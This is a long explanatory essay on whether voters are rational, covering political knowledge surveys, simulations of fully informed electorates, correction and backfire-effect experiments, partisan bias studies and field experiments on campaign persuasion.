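Even a well-established link between bad luck and votes would not prove that voters are irrational. Scott Ashworth, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Amanda Friedenberg argued in 2018 that a disaster can reveal something about the government, such as whether it had prepared for floods. *Do Natural Disasters Affect Voting Behavior* (2018) cites a study of Indian elections in which governing coalitions lost 3.25 points when rainfall was one standard deviation from the ideal level. That study, by Shawn Cole, Healy and Eric Werker, also found that fewer voters punished governments that responded vigorously. Voters can reasonably judge a government on its relief efforts, even though it cannot control the rain. A football result provides no such information about the government, which is why Fowler and Montagnes consider it the best available test of whether voters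 respond to irrelevant events.

Voters use elections both to choose better politicians and to give incumbents a reason to govern well. Using formal models, Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita argued in 2014 that reacting to irrelevant events makes voters worse at choosing politicians, but can either weaken or strengthen incumbents' incentive to govern well, depending on how politicians respond.

To see how the incentive can grow, suppose an incumbent can add one point to their expected lead by governing better, and luck then raises or lowers the lead by an amount that follows a bell curve. The table shows how much governing better raises the chance of re-election.

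| Expected lead without the effort | Luck has a standard deviation of 2 points | Luck has a standard deviation of 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | +19 percentage points | +10 percentage points |
| 6 points | +0.1 percentage points | +2.7 percentage points |

In an even race, more luck roughly halves the electoral reward for governing well. An incumbent with a six-point lead has almost no electoral reason to try harder when luck matters little, and a stronger reason when it matters more. But with more luck, this incumbent, whom voters would otherwise have kept, loses about 7% of the time instead of 0.1%.

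## Surveys of political knowledge and estimates of informed opinion

To judge a government on its record, voters need some knowledge of what it did and what it was responsible for. Surveys regularly find that many voters lack this knowledge, but they do not show how those people would vote if they knew more. Political scientists have tried to estimate this, usually with statistical models and sometimes by giving people the missing facts.

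### What people know

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Constitution Day Survey 2025* (2025) is part of an annual test of what Americans know about their constitution. It asks people whether they "happen to know" any of the three branches of government, and then to name them. It also asks which rights the First Amendment guarantees. Rozansky (2026), in *A Third of Americans Cannot Name the Three Branches of Government*, reports the results for August 2026, when 1,034 adults took part.

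| Share who could name | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All three branches of government | 65% | 65% |
| Freedom of speech | 74% | 73% |
| Freedom of religion | 39% | 43% |
| Right of assembly | 27% | 31% |
| Freedom of the press | 29% | 29% |
| Right to petition the government | 11% | 12% |

In 2026, 9% named all five rights and 24% named none. The share who could name the branches fell from 70% in 2025, but Rozansky notes that the change was not statistically significant.

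Scores were much lower in older surveys in the series. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans' Knowledge of the Branches of Government Is Declining* reported that only about a quarter of respondents could name all three branches in 2016. The figure was 66% in 2023, but the Center had changed its survey method and warned against comparing the two. A large part of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the change in method.

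Americans also overestimate foreign aid, which takes about 1% of the federal budget. They typically put it at 28%, according to a Cato Institute review of Brennan's *Against Democracy*.

The implications of such scores are less clear. A person who can't name the judiciary may still know which party would raise their taxes. Studies by Jon Krosnick and others have found that people know more about the issues they care about than general quizzes suggest. In *The Irrational Electorate*, Bartels is pessimistic about voters but agrees that the political consequences of ignorance "must be demonstrated, not assumed".

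### Errors in the tests

Some of the most quoted results came from marking answers too strictly. For years, the American National Election Studies, a series of academic surveys that much of this research relies on, appeared to show that hardly anyone knew who the Chief Justice of the Supreme Court was. James Gibson and Gregory Caldeira re-examined the recorded answers and reported in 2009 that many people marked wrong evidently did know. For instance, someone who called William Rehnquist a Supreme Court justice could be marked wrong for leaving out "Chief".

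The choice of questions affects comparisons of political knowledge between groups. Efrén Pérez found in 2015 that the gap between white and Latino Americans narrowed considerably when the quiz included questions on Latino politics. Patrick Kraft and Kathleen Dolan reported in 2023 that the gap between men and women was no longer statistically significant once the quiz balanced topics that each sex tends to know about. These studies show that a short quiz is a poor basis for judging which groups are politically competent, a judgment that anyone designing a voting test would have to make. They do not show that any of these groups knows more in total than researchers had thought.

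Guessing causes a different error. If 40% of people know the answer to a true-or-false question and the other 60% guess, about 30% will give the wrong answer. A newspaper may then report that three in ten Americans believe the false answer, though they were only guessing. Matthew Graham (2022) asked the same people the same questions more than once. Those who endorsed a falsehood were usually much less certain than those who answered correctly, and more likely to change their answer the next time, so many apparent false beliefs are closer to ignorance.

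Democrats and Republicans also differ less in their factual beliefs than the best-known examples suggest. Carolyn Roush and Gaurav Sood collected a large set of factual questions on which the two parties might be expected to disagree, and found that they differed by more than ten percentage points on fewer than one in three. The belief that the deficit had grown under Clinton, which Achen and Bartels use as evidence, is therefore not typical.

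These corrections make the public look less ignorant and less misinformed, though not well informed. They don't show whether people would vote differently if they had the knowledge they lack.

### How to simulate an informed electorate

Researchers usually estimate the information effect from an ordinary survey. Larry Bartels's method, in *Uninformed votes* (1996), works like this for an election with two candidates:

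1. Give each respondent a knowledge score, I, between 0 and 1. Bartels used the interviewer's impression of how well informed the person was, while others have used quiz results.
2. Estimate how the chance of voting for a given candidate depends on knowledge and on background traits such as age, income, education, race, sex, religion and region.
3. Set every respondent's knowledge to 1, leave the background traits alone, and predict the votes again.
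4. Compare the two sets of predictions.

The model in the second step is

P = Φ[I × Xβ + (1 − I) × Xγ]

Here P is the chance that a person votes for the candidate, and X is the person's background traits. The weights β describe how those traits affect the votes of fully informed people, and the weights γ describe how they affect the votes of people with no information. The function Φ, taken from the bell curve, turns any number into a probability. Setting I to 1 removes γ, so the informed prediction is Φ(Xβ).

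The model gives a voter with I = 0.5, Xβ = 0.5 and Xγ = 0 a 60% chance of voting for the candidate, and a 69% chance if fully informed, a gap of nine points. For a second voter with the same I and Xγ but Xβ = −0.25, full information lowers the chance from 45% to 40%. The average gap is seven points, but because the two voters move in opposite directions, full information raises the candidate's expected share of their votes by only two points.

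Bartels found the same pattern in the presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. An individual's chance of voting for a candidate differed from the informed prediction by about ten percentage points on average, which put people's actual votes about halfway between the informed prediction and a coin flip. The election result differed by an average of three points, because most of the individual differences cancelled out.

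The remaining error leaned in a consistent direction. Incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democratic candidates almost two points better. If these estimates are right, they support two of the five steps in the argument from bias: that errors lean the same way and that errors can change collective decisions.

Scott Althaus applied the method to opinions on policy, using surveys from 1988 and 1992. Simulated informed opinion differed from measured opinion by roughly seven percentage points on average. Full information moved opinion to the left on some issues and to the right on others. Caplan writes in *Erikson, Althaus, and Why I'm Grateful to be in Econ* that the results fit his own. He also quotes an unconvinced political scientist, Robert Erikson, who points out that the simulated public wants more free-market solutions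 and fewer government services but is more willing to pay taxes. A voter worried about government debt could reasonably hold all three views, but the combination means that neither political side can claim the informed public's support.

### Whether knowledge causes the difference

People don't acquire political knowledge at random, so those who have it may differ from those who don't in other ways. The simulation assigns a poorly informed retired labourer the opinions of the few retired labourers who follow politics closely. Those few may be more argumentative, have more educated friends, or have become interested in politics because of views they already held. If so, teaching the others the same facts would not give them the same opinions.

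Douglas Pierce tested this in 2015 with surveys from the elections of 1992 to 2008. He first checked how easily the method finds an effect by replacing knowledge with a variable that should have little to do with voting, the number of adults in the respondent's household. Including this number improved the model significantly in three of the five elections. The model has many ways to fit chance patterns in the data because it includes interactions between the variable of interest and each of about 20 background traits.

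Pierce then simulated changes in two basic values, authoritarianism and egalitarianism, instead of a rise in knowledge. In nine of the twelve comparisons he could make, the confidence interval for the resulting votes overlapped with the interval for fully informed votes. Pierce concluded that the predicted shifts probably reflect the psychology of well-informed people more than the information they have, although overlapping intervals do not prove that the two simulations agree.

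Some of these problems are smaller in panel surveys, which question the same people several times. Matthew Levendusky (2011) compared several ways of removing the bias that comes from questioning people only once. The estimated effects of information on political behaviour often fell to between a quarter and a half of their original size. If Bartels's three-point gap shrank as much, it would be between 0.75 and 1.5 points, although Levendusky did not estimate effects on election results.

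In *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies*, Sekhon matched panel members who were alike at the start of a campaign, then compared those whose level of information changed with those whose level did not. In the United States, the two groups' voting intentions differed in September, but by election day the difference was no longer significant. In Mexico's 2000 election, the difference lasted until the vote. Sekhon's explanation is that established parties, interest groups and polls give poorly informed Americans enough cues to vote as better-informed Americans do, and that these institutions are weaker or missing in new democracies.

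Failing to detect a difference does not prove that there is none, particularly when matching reduces the number of people compared. But Sekhon measured information with interviewers' ratings, factual questions and knowledge of the campaign, and got similar results from each, so the finding does not depend on a single weak measure.

Sekhon does not claim that American voters choose well. Well-informed and poorly informed people may make the same mistake, and comparing them would not reveal it. If everybody were well informed, candidates would also campaign differently and newspapers would cover different things, so voters would face a different choice from the one in the data. A survey can therefore help to estimate how one better-informed person would vote, but not how the 1992 election would have turned out if everybody had been well informed.

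### Giving people the facts

An experiment can assign information at random, which a survey cannot. Martin Gilens reported in 2001 that telling Americans that crime had been falling reduced support for spending more on prisons, and that telling them how little of the budget went to foreign aid reduced support for cutting that aid. In 2000, James Kuklinski and colleagues had found that Illinois residents given six correct facts about welfare had policy preferences no different from those of residents who were not given them. The two results are compatible, because Gilens gave people one striking fact that bore directly on the question, whereas a list of statistics is easy to ignore. Also, someone who objects to welfare in principle has no reason to change their mind on learning that it costs less than they thought.

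*Before and After* (Duffy and Cole, 2005) describes a British survey that asked people for their views on subjects including the National Health Service and membership of the European Union, gave them a short factual quiz, and then told them the correct answers. About a fifth of those who had been wrong were prepared to change their views. The survey had no control group, so nobody can tell how many said so because the interviewer seemed to expect it. Taken at face value, the result suggests that most of these people's opinions did not depend on the figure they had got wrong.

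People respond more to information when they know little about the person it concerns. In the Niskanen Center's *When information about candidates persuades voters*, a researcher describes an experiment from the 2020 presidential election in which messages about Joe Biden, favourable or hostile, moved the vote margin by about four points, while messages about Donald Trump moved it by about one and a half. Voters had already watched Trump govern for nearly four years, so they had less to learn about him. The researcher expects effects outside a survey to be smaller.

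A more ambitious method is the deliberative poll, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin. Organisers survey a random sample, bring the respondents together for a weekend to read balanced briefings, question experts and talk in small groups, and then survey them again. *Knowledge and collective preferences* (Sturgis 2003) compared this method with statistical simulation, using the same respondents for both. Under both methods, political awareness strongly affected opinion on a range of major policies, which is some evidence that the effects found in simulations are not entirely spurious. But participants in a deliberative poll also spend two days together, so any change in their views cannot be attributed to information alone.

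Outside experiments, information tends to reach the people who need it least. Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson found that the users of a newspaper's online voter guide were mainly people who already knew and cared about politics. Promoting the guide more widely did not narrow the difference. Publishing more information may therefore change few votes, even if many people would vote differently with full information.

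### The public and the economists

Caplan made a related comparison of economic beliefs, using professional economists in place of well-informed citizens. His data came from the 1996 Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy, in which the *Washington Post*, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard University put the same questions to 1,510 randomly chosen adults and 250 economists with doctorates. For many of the questions, respondents said whether a possible problem was a major reason, a minor reason or not a reason why the economy was not doing better.

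Some of the largest disagreements concerned foreign aid, immigration, company profits and jobs moving abroad. On average, the public rated each of these between a minor and a major reason, while economists rated each between no reason and a minor one. Most of the public also blamed a recent rise in petrol prices on oil companies seeking higher profits, whereas most economists attributed it to supply and demand.

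Economists earn more than most people and rarely lose their jobs to imports, which might explain why their views on the economy differ from the public's. Caplan tested this by estimating how far people's answers depended on their income, job security and other personal circumstances, as well as on their party and ideology. Together, these factors explained no more than about 20% of the gap between economists and the public. Caplan attributes the rest to economists' knowledge. He also used the estimates to predict what an "enlightened public" would believe, meaning people with the public's own mix of incomes and political views but an economist's training. Bartels did the same calculation using a high knowledge score instead of a doctorate in economics.

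It therefore has the same weakness, since people who already trust markets may be more likely to become economists. Asking whether someone is liberal or conservative measures that trust only roughly. Some of the survey's questions also mix fact with value. Whether profits are too high depends partly on what one thinks shareholders deserve, and economists have no special authority on that.

Experts can also share a mistake, so a gap between their views and the public's is not always the public's error. In 1996 most economists thought that trade did little lasting harm to American workers. In 2013 David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to competition from Chinese imports, with the losses concentrated in particular districts. Their finding does not show that the public was right about the whole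 economy in 1996, and many consumers gained from cheaper goods.

On foreign aid, however, the economists' answer follows from arithmetic, because a programme that takes so little of the budget can't be a major reason for slow growth, whatever one thinks of its purpose. The public's answers to several other questions also lean towards blaming foreigners and businesses. Caplan's survey is therefore decent evidence that some economic errors do not cancel out. It measures beliefs, though, not how many votes they decide.

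### Voting "correctly"

The political scientists Richard Lau and David Redlawsk proposed a standard that depends less on experts. They define a correct vote as one for the candidate the voter would have chosen with full information, given their own values and priorities. In *An Exploration of Correct Voting in Recent U.S. Presidential Elections*, Lau, Andersen and Redlawsk treat correct voting as depending on the campaign and on characteristics of the voter, such as ability and motivation.

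In an experiment published in 1997, Lau and Redlawsk first measured how often people vote as they would with fuller information. Participants looked up information about invented candidates during a mock campaign on a computer, and then voted. Afterwards they saw much fuller information and could say whether they would have voted differently. About 70% stood by their choice.

Nobody can repeat that procedure for a past election, so for real votes the researchers used survey answers to score each candidate. The score adds up how well the candidate matches the respondent's party, policy positions and opinion of the government's performance, and the candidate with the higher score counts as the correct choice. By this measure, about 75% of voters chose correctly in the five presidential elections from 1972 to 1988. In a later book, *How Voters Decide*, the average was about 70%, and Lau and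 Redlawsk write that they were "pleasantly surprised".

Tossing a coin between two candidates would produce a correct vote 50% of the time. If everyone either knew the right candidate or guessed, a correct-vote rate of 70% would mean that 40% knew and 60% guessed. Bartels argues that whether this is good enough depends on whether the mistakes favor one candidate. Suppose an incumbent is the right choice for 47% of voters and a challenger for 53%. If 30% of each group vote for the wrong candidate, the challenger still wins. If the error rate is 30% among voters who should choose the challenger but 25% among those who should choose the incumbent, the incumbent wins with just over 51%. When so many people vote incorrectly, a small difference between the two error rates is enough to change a close result, and Bartels reported finding an advantage for incumbents.

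Bartels also thinks the standard is too easy to meet. It takes people's party loyalty, policy positions and opinion of the government as given, although each of these may rest on a mistake. A voter who wrongly believes that inflation has risen and votes against the government for that reason counts as having voted correctly.

In other cases the standard is too strict. The researchers decide which considerations go into the score, so voters may be scored as making an error if they reject a candidate they agree with because they think the candidate is dishonest. Supporters of a third candidate with no chance of winning, such as Ross Perot in 1992, may also be scored as making an error if they avoid wasting their vote by choosing whichever of the other two they prefer. Some of the 25% to 30% who voted "incorrectly" therefore knew what they were doing, and some of those who voted "correctly"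 relied on false beliefs.

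## Experiments on how people treat unwelcome evidence

Better information does little good if people reject it whenever they dislike what it implies. Such strong motivated reasoning would explain why some false political beliefs survive years of contrary reporting, and it would make voters' errors hard to correct. Since the 1970s, psychologists and political scientists have tested for it by giving people evidence on both sides of a dispute and recording how they respond.

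### Rating arguments for and against

*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) reports the classic political version, two experiments on gun control and affirmative action with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University. Each student searched for arguments on one issue and rated arguments on the other. They answered the same six attitude questions before and after each task.

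In the search task, students opened eight of 16 hidden arguments on a computer, each labelled with its source, such as the National Rifle Association. In the rating task, they read four arguments for a policy and four against it, and scored the strength of each from 0 to 100. They were told to be even-handed and that they would have to explain the controversy to other students.

The students who knew most about politics took 70% to 75% of their arguments from groups on their own side. They also rated their own side's arguments as stronger and spent 25% to 50% longer on opposing ones. When students in the second experiment listed their thoughts, most of their comments on opposing arguments were objections. Students with strong views behaved similarly in the rating task, while those with weak views or little knowledge usually showed much less bias.

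Reading a balanced set of arguments also made some students more extreme. Among the 44 most knowledgeable students who rated arguments on affirmative action, those who started 10 points from the middle of the attitude scale ended up about 13 points from it.

The evidence for this polarisation is weaker than the evidence for the biased ratings. It comes from groups of about 40 students at one university, and Taber and Lodge acknowledge that earlier attempts to measure polarisation directly had mostly failed. In 2020 Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock reported three much larger experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. People on both sides tended to shift their views towards the information they received.

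Taber and Lodge were unsure whether to call the students they tested irrational. Someone who has thought hard about gun control has some reason to trust their own conclusions more than a pressure group's leaflet. But a person who reinterprets every new fact to fit an old opinion can no longer learn from events.

### The rise and fall of the backfire effect

A more alarming claim was that correcting a false belief can strengthen it. In *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler 2010), students read mock news articles in which a politician made a misleading statement, and some versions included a paragraph correcting it. One article quoted President George W. Bush defending the Iraq war, and the correction described an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction before the invasion. Among conservatives, 32% of those who read the uncorrected article believed that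 Iraq had such weapons, compared with 64% of those who read the correction. Among everyone else, the correction lowered belief from 22% to 13%.

Only 33 conservatives took part, so if about half read each version, the 95% confidence interval for the 32-point difference runs from roughly zero to 64 points. A correction of the claim that Bush's tax cuts had raised government revenue also backfired, increasing belief in the claim among 60 conservatives from 36% to 67%. But when Nyhan and Reifler repeated the Iraq experiment with simpler wording a few months later, the correction made conservatives' beliefs more accurate. Another correction, of the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research, worked on conservatives and moderates but made no clear difference to liberals.

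The backfire effect nevertheless became a standard example of voters' irrationality, and Somin cites it in his case for limiting what voters decide. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2017) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and found none that backfired. An early draft covering 36 issues had found one case, again about Iraq's weapons, but Poynter (2016) reported that it depended on how the researchers phrased the correction. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved accuracy on 85% of the issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

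Nyhan, one of the original researchers, now accepts that backfire is very rare. His 2021 paper, *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, concludes that corrections usually make beliefs somewhat more accurate, though less so on real political questions than on other subjects. Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues found that Donald Trump's supporters who were randomly assigned to see fact-checks changed their views even on the claim that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election.

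Some of the remaining disagreement about facts may be insincere. Democrats and Republicans usually give more similar responses when researchers pay them for correct answers, which suggests that some people otherwise say whatever flatters their party. Nyhan cautions that payment may instead make people think harder or guess differently. Payment also has only a modest effect on the most prominent disputes, where most people seem to mean what they say.

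### How long a correction lasts

Much of the gain in accuracy can disappear within days or weeks. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* compared people who saw a false claim, a fact-check, both or neither. The table shows their average belief in the false claims, where higher numbers mean stronger belief. People who saw neither scored 4.29.

| What people saw | Belief soon afterwards | Belief after a delay |
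|---|---|---|
| Only the false claim | 3.88 | 5.06 |
| Only the fact-check | 2.37 | 3.99 |
| The claim and the fact-check | 1.92 | 3.82 |

Compared with seeing nothing, seeing the fact-check alone lowered belief by 1.92 points at first and by 0.30 after the delay, which could be due to chance. The correction's effect faded less among people who had also seen the claim. At first, their belief was 1.96 points lower than that of people who had seen only the claim, and after the delay it was still 1.24 points lower, partly because belief had risen among those who saw only the claim.

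*Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports a larger test, two preregistered experiments with 6,983 people, in which the effects of fact-checks also largely disappeared within two weeks. Simple reminders made the effects last longer. But *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, cites successful trials of fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom, where most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

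Outside experiments, many people never see the correction. Nyhan cites a study of web browsing before the 2016 election in which only 3% of those who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy site also read the fact-check. People may also keep hearing the false claim from politicians they trust. In April 2011, Barack Obama released a birth certificate showing he was born in Hawaii. The share of Americans who believed he was born in the United States rose at once but had fallen back to its earlier level by 2012.

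False beliefs can therefore persist even though most people respond sensibly to the corrections they read. The problem seems easier to solve than the backfire effect implied, but a single correction is unlikely to solve it.

### Partisan bias on the left and right

People can move towards the evidence and still give it too little weight. Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, combined 51 American experiments with a total of 18,815 participants to measure partisan bias, which they define as judging the same information more favourably when it supports one's own politics. In a typical experiment, people judged either a study whose methods were always the same but whose results varied, or a policy that the researchers attributed to one party or the other.

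The meta-analysis reports correlations (r), which run from 0 for no bias to 1 for the strongest possible bias. The last column gives the approximate equivalent in d.

| Studies or participants | r | d |
|---|---|---|
| All 51 studies | 0.245 | 0.51 |
| 42 published studies | 0.266 | 0.55 |
| 9 unpublished studies | 0.139 | 0.28 |
| Liberals | 0.235 | 0.48 |
| Conservatives | 0.255 | 0.53 |

The difference in bias between liberals and conservatives was small enough to be due to chance. The gap between published and unpublished studies suggests some publication bias, although another test showed no sign of it. Partisan bias also varied so much that Ditto and colleagues expect its true size to be near zero in some settings and about twice the average in others.

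If liberals and conservatives err equally in opposite directions, their errors partly cancel in an evenly divided electorate. But even when the two sides are similarly biased on average across many topics, one can be much more biased than the other on particular issues.

### Why unbiased people can disagree about the same study

Jonathan Baron and John Jost objected that these experiments may have measured reasonable inference instead of bias. People who have good grounds for a belief should be more suspicious of a study that contradicts it, just as a chemist would doubt a student's report that water boils at 50°C at sea level.

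Suppose Anna thinks there is an 80% chance that a gun law reduces crime, and Ben puts the chance at 20%. Both think a new study is equally likely to be sound or flawed. A sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and a flawed one 50% of the time. The study reports that the law reduces crime.

If the study is sound, Anna would expect this result with a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If it is flawed, the probability is 0.5. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

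P(sound | result) = (0.5 × 0.74) / (0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.60

Ben thinks a sound study would have only a 26% chance of producing this result, so he puts the chance that the study is sound at 34%. Anna and Ben therefore disagree about the study's quality, although neither is biased.

They do, however, change their minds about the law in the same direction. Allowing for the chance that the study is flawed, its result has a probability of 0.7 if the law works and 0.3 if it does not. Bayes' rule multiplies each person's odds that the law works by 0.7/0.3:

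| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law works, before the study | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that the study is sound, after seeing the result | 60% | 34% |
| Chance that the law works, after seeing the result | 90% | 37% |

A second, independent study of the same kind with the opposite result would return both people to their original beliefs. In this simple case, Bayes' rule explains why people rate evidence differently, but it cannot explain a backfire effect or the polarisation that Taber and Lodge reported. Alan Jern and colleagues showed in 2014 that more complicated models can produce polarisation among people who follow the rule.

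Ditto and colleagues replied in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019) that they had chosen the studies least open to this objection, leaving out those that measured only people's general attitudes and keeping those that asked them to judge the information itself. But Anna and Ben disagree in their judgments of the information itself. Also, 27 of the 51 studies varied the source, often by changing which party backed a policy. If people usually agree with a party, its endorsement is a reasonable clue that they would like the policy. The average of 0.245 is therefore better read as a measure of how differently partisans judge the same material than of how irrational they are.

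### Attempts to isolate the motive

A few experiments are designed to rule out the possibility that people distrust unwelcome evidence only because it conflicts with what they already believe. In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), the economist Michael Thaler asked people for a guess that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was higher or lower, and judged whether it came from a reliable source. Since they thought both directions equally likely, they had no reason to judge the source by the message's direction. They still tended to trust messages that pointed towards the answer their party would prefer.

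Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, gave some people a fact relevant to a political opinion and asked for that opinion. They asked others what they would think if the same statement were true. People adjusted their opinions less to the real fact than to the hypothetical one, especially when the fact was unfavourable to their side. This fits motivated reasoning, though people can doubt a real claim but not one they have been told to assume. They may also be poor at predicting how far a fact would change their minds.

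The most direct test on voting questions uses another property of Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies the odds by one number for each piece of information, and the result is the same in any order, so the order in which people receive two pieces of information should not affect their final belief. If party loyalty distorts how people read an argument, the distortion should be greater when they learn their party's position first.

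In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) showed 1,500 American partisans information about six real ballot measures that had supporters in both parties. Each participant saw endorsements from one party's politicians, opposition from the other's, and a reason to vote for or against the measure, in random order. Endorsements from participants' own party had more than twice the influence of a favourable reason. Participants also rated reasons that fitted their earlier opinion about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, much as in earlier studies. But the endorsements had no more influence when they came first, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a substantial effect of order.

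A companion experiment removed the party information and assigned people to argue for or against a measure. When people learned their side only after reading about the measure, those arguing in favour were about 7 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. The gap was nearly 12 points when people knew their side from the start. Little and Nunnari suggest that people's reasoning is biased mainly when they have a case to make, which could make activists and politicians more prone to bias than ordinary voters.

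The experiment cannot detect bias that shaped people's opinions beforehand, but it does weaken the common inference that voters who follow their party on a ballot measure must be distorting the arguments.

### Whether numerate people are more biased

Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues claimed that people who are better with numbers use that skill to defend their side, which would weaken the case for epistocracy. In a study first circulated in 2013, they showed about 1,100 Americans the results of an invented trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of the cream's users improved, compared with 84% of the others, but the cream looks effective because 223 is the largest number.

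Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Crime had risen in some versions and fallen in others. Highly numerate people interpreted the skin cream results more accurately than less numerate people did. On the handgun ban, they were about 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics than when it didn't. Among less numerate people, the gap was about 25 points. Kahan and colleagues inferred that numerate people look past a tempting first impression mainly when they dislike it.

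Later studies offer little support for the claim about numeracy. Paul Connor and colleagues ran a modified replication on immigration with 746 Western Europeans and found that politics affected people's answers but did not divide numerate people more than others. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, nationally representative US sample.

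In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) measured analytic thinking with short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. They then compared people's beliefs after seeing new evidence with what Bayes' rule implied. People who did better on the puzzles tended to have beliefs closer to that standard. Taber and Lodge's finding that politically knowledgeable students were more biased may still hold, because knowing a lot about politics is different from reasoning well, and people with strong loyalties tend to follow politics more closely. High scorers on a test of political knowledge could therefore be disproportionately committed partisans, even if high scorers on a test of numeracy are not.

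### Accepting the facts without changing the vote

People can accept an unwelcome fact and still avoid its political implications. In 2019 Martin Bisgaard reported four experiments, in more than one country, that gave people good or bad news about the economy. Supporters and opponents of the government both updated their view of the economy in the right direction. But supporters credited the government for good news and blamed other causes for bad news, while opponents did the reverse.

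Corrections often make people's beliefs more accurate without changing their support for a candidate. During the 2016 American campaign, Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood tested fact-checks of Trump's claims about crime and jobs. The fact-checks made even his supporters' beliefs more accurate, but had no measurable effect on how favourably people viewed him. In France in 2017, Oscar Barrera and colleagues found that fact-checks of Marine Le Pen's claims about immigration improved people's knowledge but did not reduce support for her.

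The voters may have been reasonable despite these results. Someone who backs a candidate because of taxes or abortion has little reason to switch over one false statistic, and many people already expect politicians to exaggerate. The Bayesian explanation may also account for some of the selective blame, since a voter with good reason to think a government competent should be quicker to suspect outside causes when the economy shrinks. Policy opinions also sometimes follow the facts. Nyhan cites evidence that people who become more convinced of climate change also increase their support for action against it.

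Selective blame still makes it harder to hold governments to account. *Motivated Reasoning and Democratic Accountability* (Little, Schnakenberg and Turner, 2022) presents a formal model in which motivated reasoning leads voters with different loyalties to hold different beliefs and also makes voters' beliefs respond less to how well the government performs. In the model, the harm to accountability comes mainly from this weaker response.

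Suppose 40% of voters always credit the government, 40% always blame it, and the other 20% judge its record. If a good record wins 70% of that last group and a bad one wins 30%, the government gets 54% of the vote with a good record and 46% with a bad one, so its record decides the election. If half of the voters who judged the record become loyal partisans, split equally between the two sides, the government gets 52% or 48%. Its record still decides the result, but a smaller chance event could now overturn it. If 20% still judge the record but the loyal groups are 46% for the government and 34% against, the government wins with 52% even after a bad record.

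## Experiments on political persuasion

Critics say that voters cling to their opinions whatever the evidence, a complaint encouraged by research on motivated reasoning. They also say that campaigns, party leaders and now AI chatbots can persuade voters of almost anything, which is hard to reconcile with the first complaint. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, attribute the second view to much academic research and popular commentary. They tested it on voters' choices between candidates in American general elections, where easy manipulation would do the most damage.

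### Campaign contact and advertisements

Kalla and Broockman combined the results of 40 existing field experiments and added nine of their own. In a typical experiment, a campaign picks voters at random from a list and phones them, visits them or sends them mail. A survey or local election results then show whether those voters favoured its candidate more than the voters it left alone. The table gives the average effects in the existing studies.

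| Type of election and timing | Average effect (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General elections, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General elections, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General elections, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primaries | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

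The best estimate is that campaign contact close to a general election wins over about one voter in 800. Experiments on door-to-door visits by an organisation called Working America found an average effect of zero. Contact earlier in the campaign often seemed to work when researchers surveyed voters straight away, but the few studies that surveyed them again later found no remaining effect.

Rival campaigns cannot have hidden the effect by answering each message, because they didn't know which voters the experimenters had picked. Kalla and Broockman explain the result by the party label. By the last weeks of a campaign, most voters have heard the main arguments in the news, and few have a reason to abandon their usual party. Ballot measures carry no party label, and contact did change votes on them, although 12 of the 23 estimates come from a single study of mailings. Kalla and Broockman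 also describe the effect in primaries as clear, but its confidence interval includes zero.

Campaign contact occasionally persuades voters in general elections. In one experiment, a campaign used a survey to find persuadable voters and wrote to them about its opponent's unpopular position, gaining 3.9 points. Few campaigns can do this on a large scale, since most voters do not answer such surveys. The experiments do not measure what candidates gain by changing their positions or attracting news coverage.

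Those studies included little on television advertising. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, filled much of the gap with 59 experiments on 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign. Each week for 29 weeks, they showed a new sample of Americans either current campaign advertisements or one for car insurance, then asked them about the candidates. About 34,000 people took part. On average, an advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, though the change in voting intentions could be due to chance.

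Coppock and colleagues found little sign that the small average effect hid large effects on some people. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally, and attacks worked about as well as praise. The weekly results also show how publication bias could mislead. If journals had published only the statistically significant effects on opinion, readers would have seen one advertisement that backfired by nearly half a point on the five-point scale and another that shifted opinion the intended way by more than half a point, and they might have invented theories to explain the difference.

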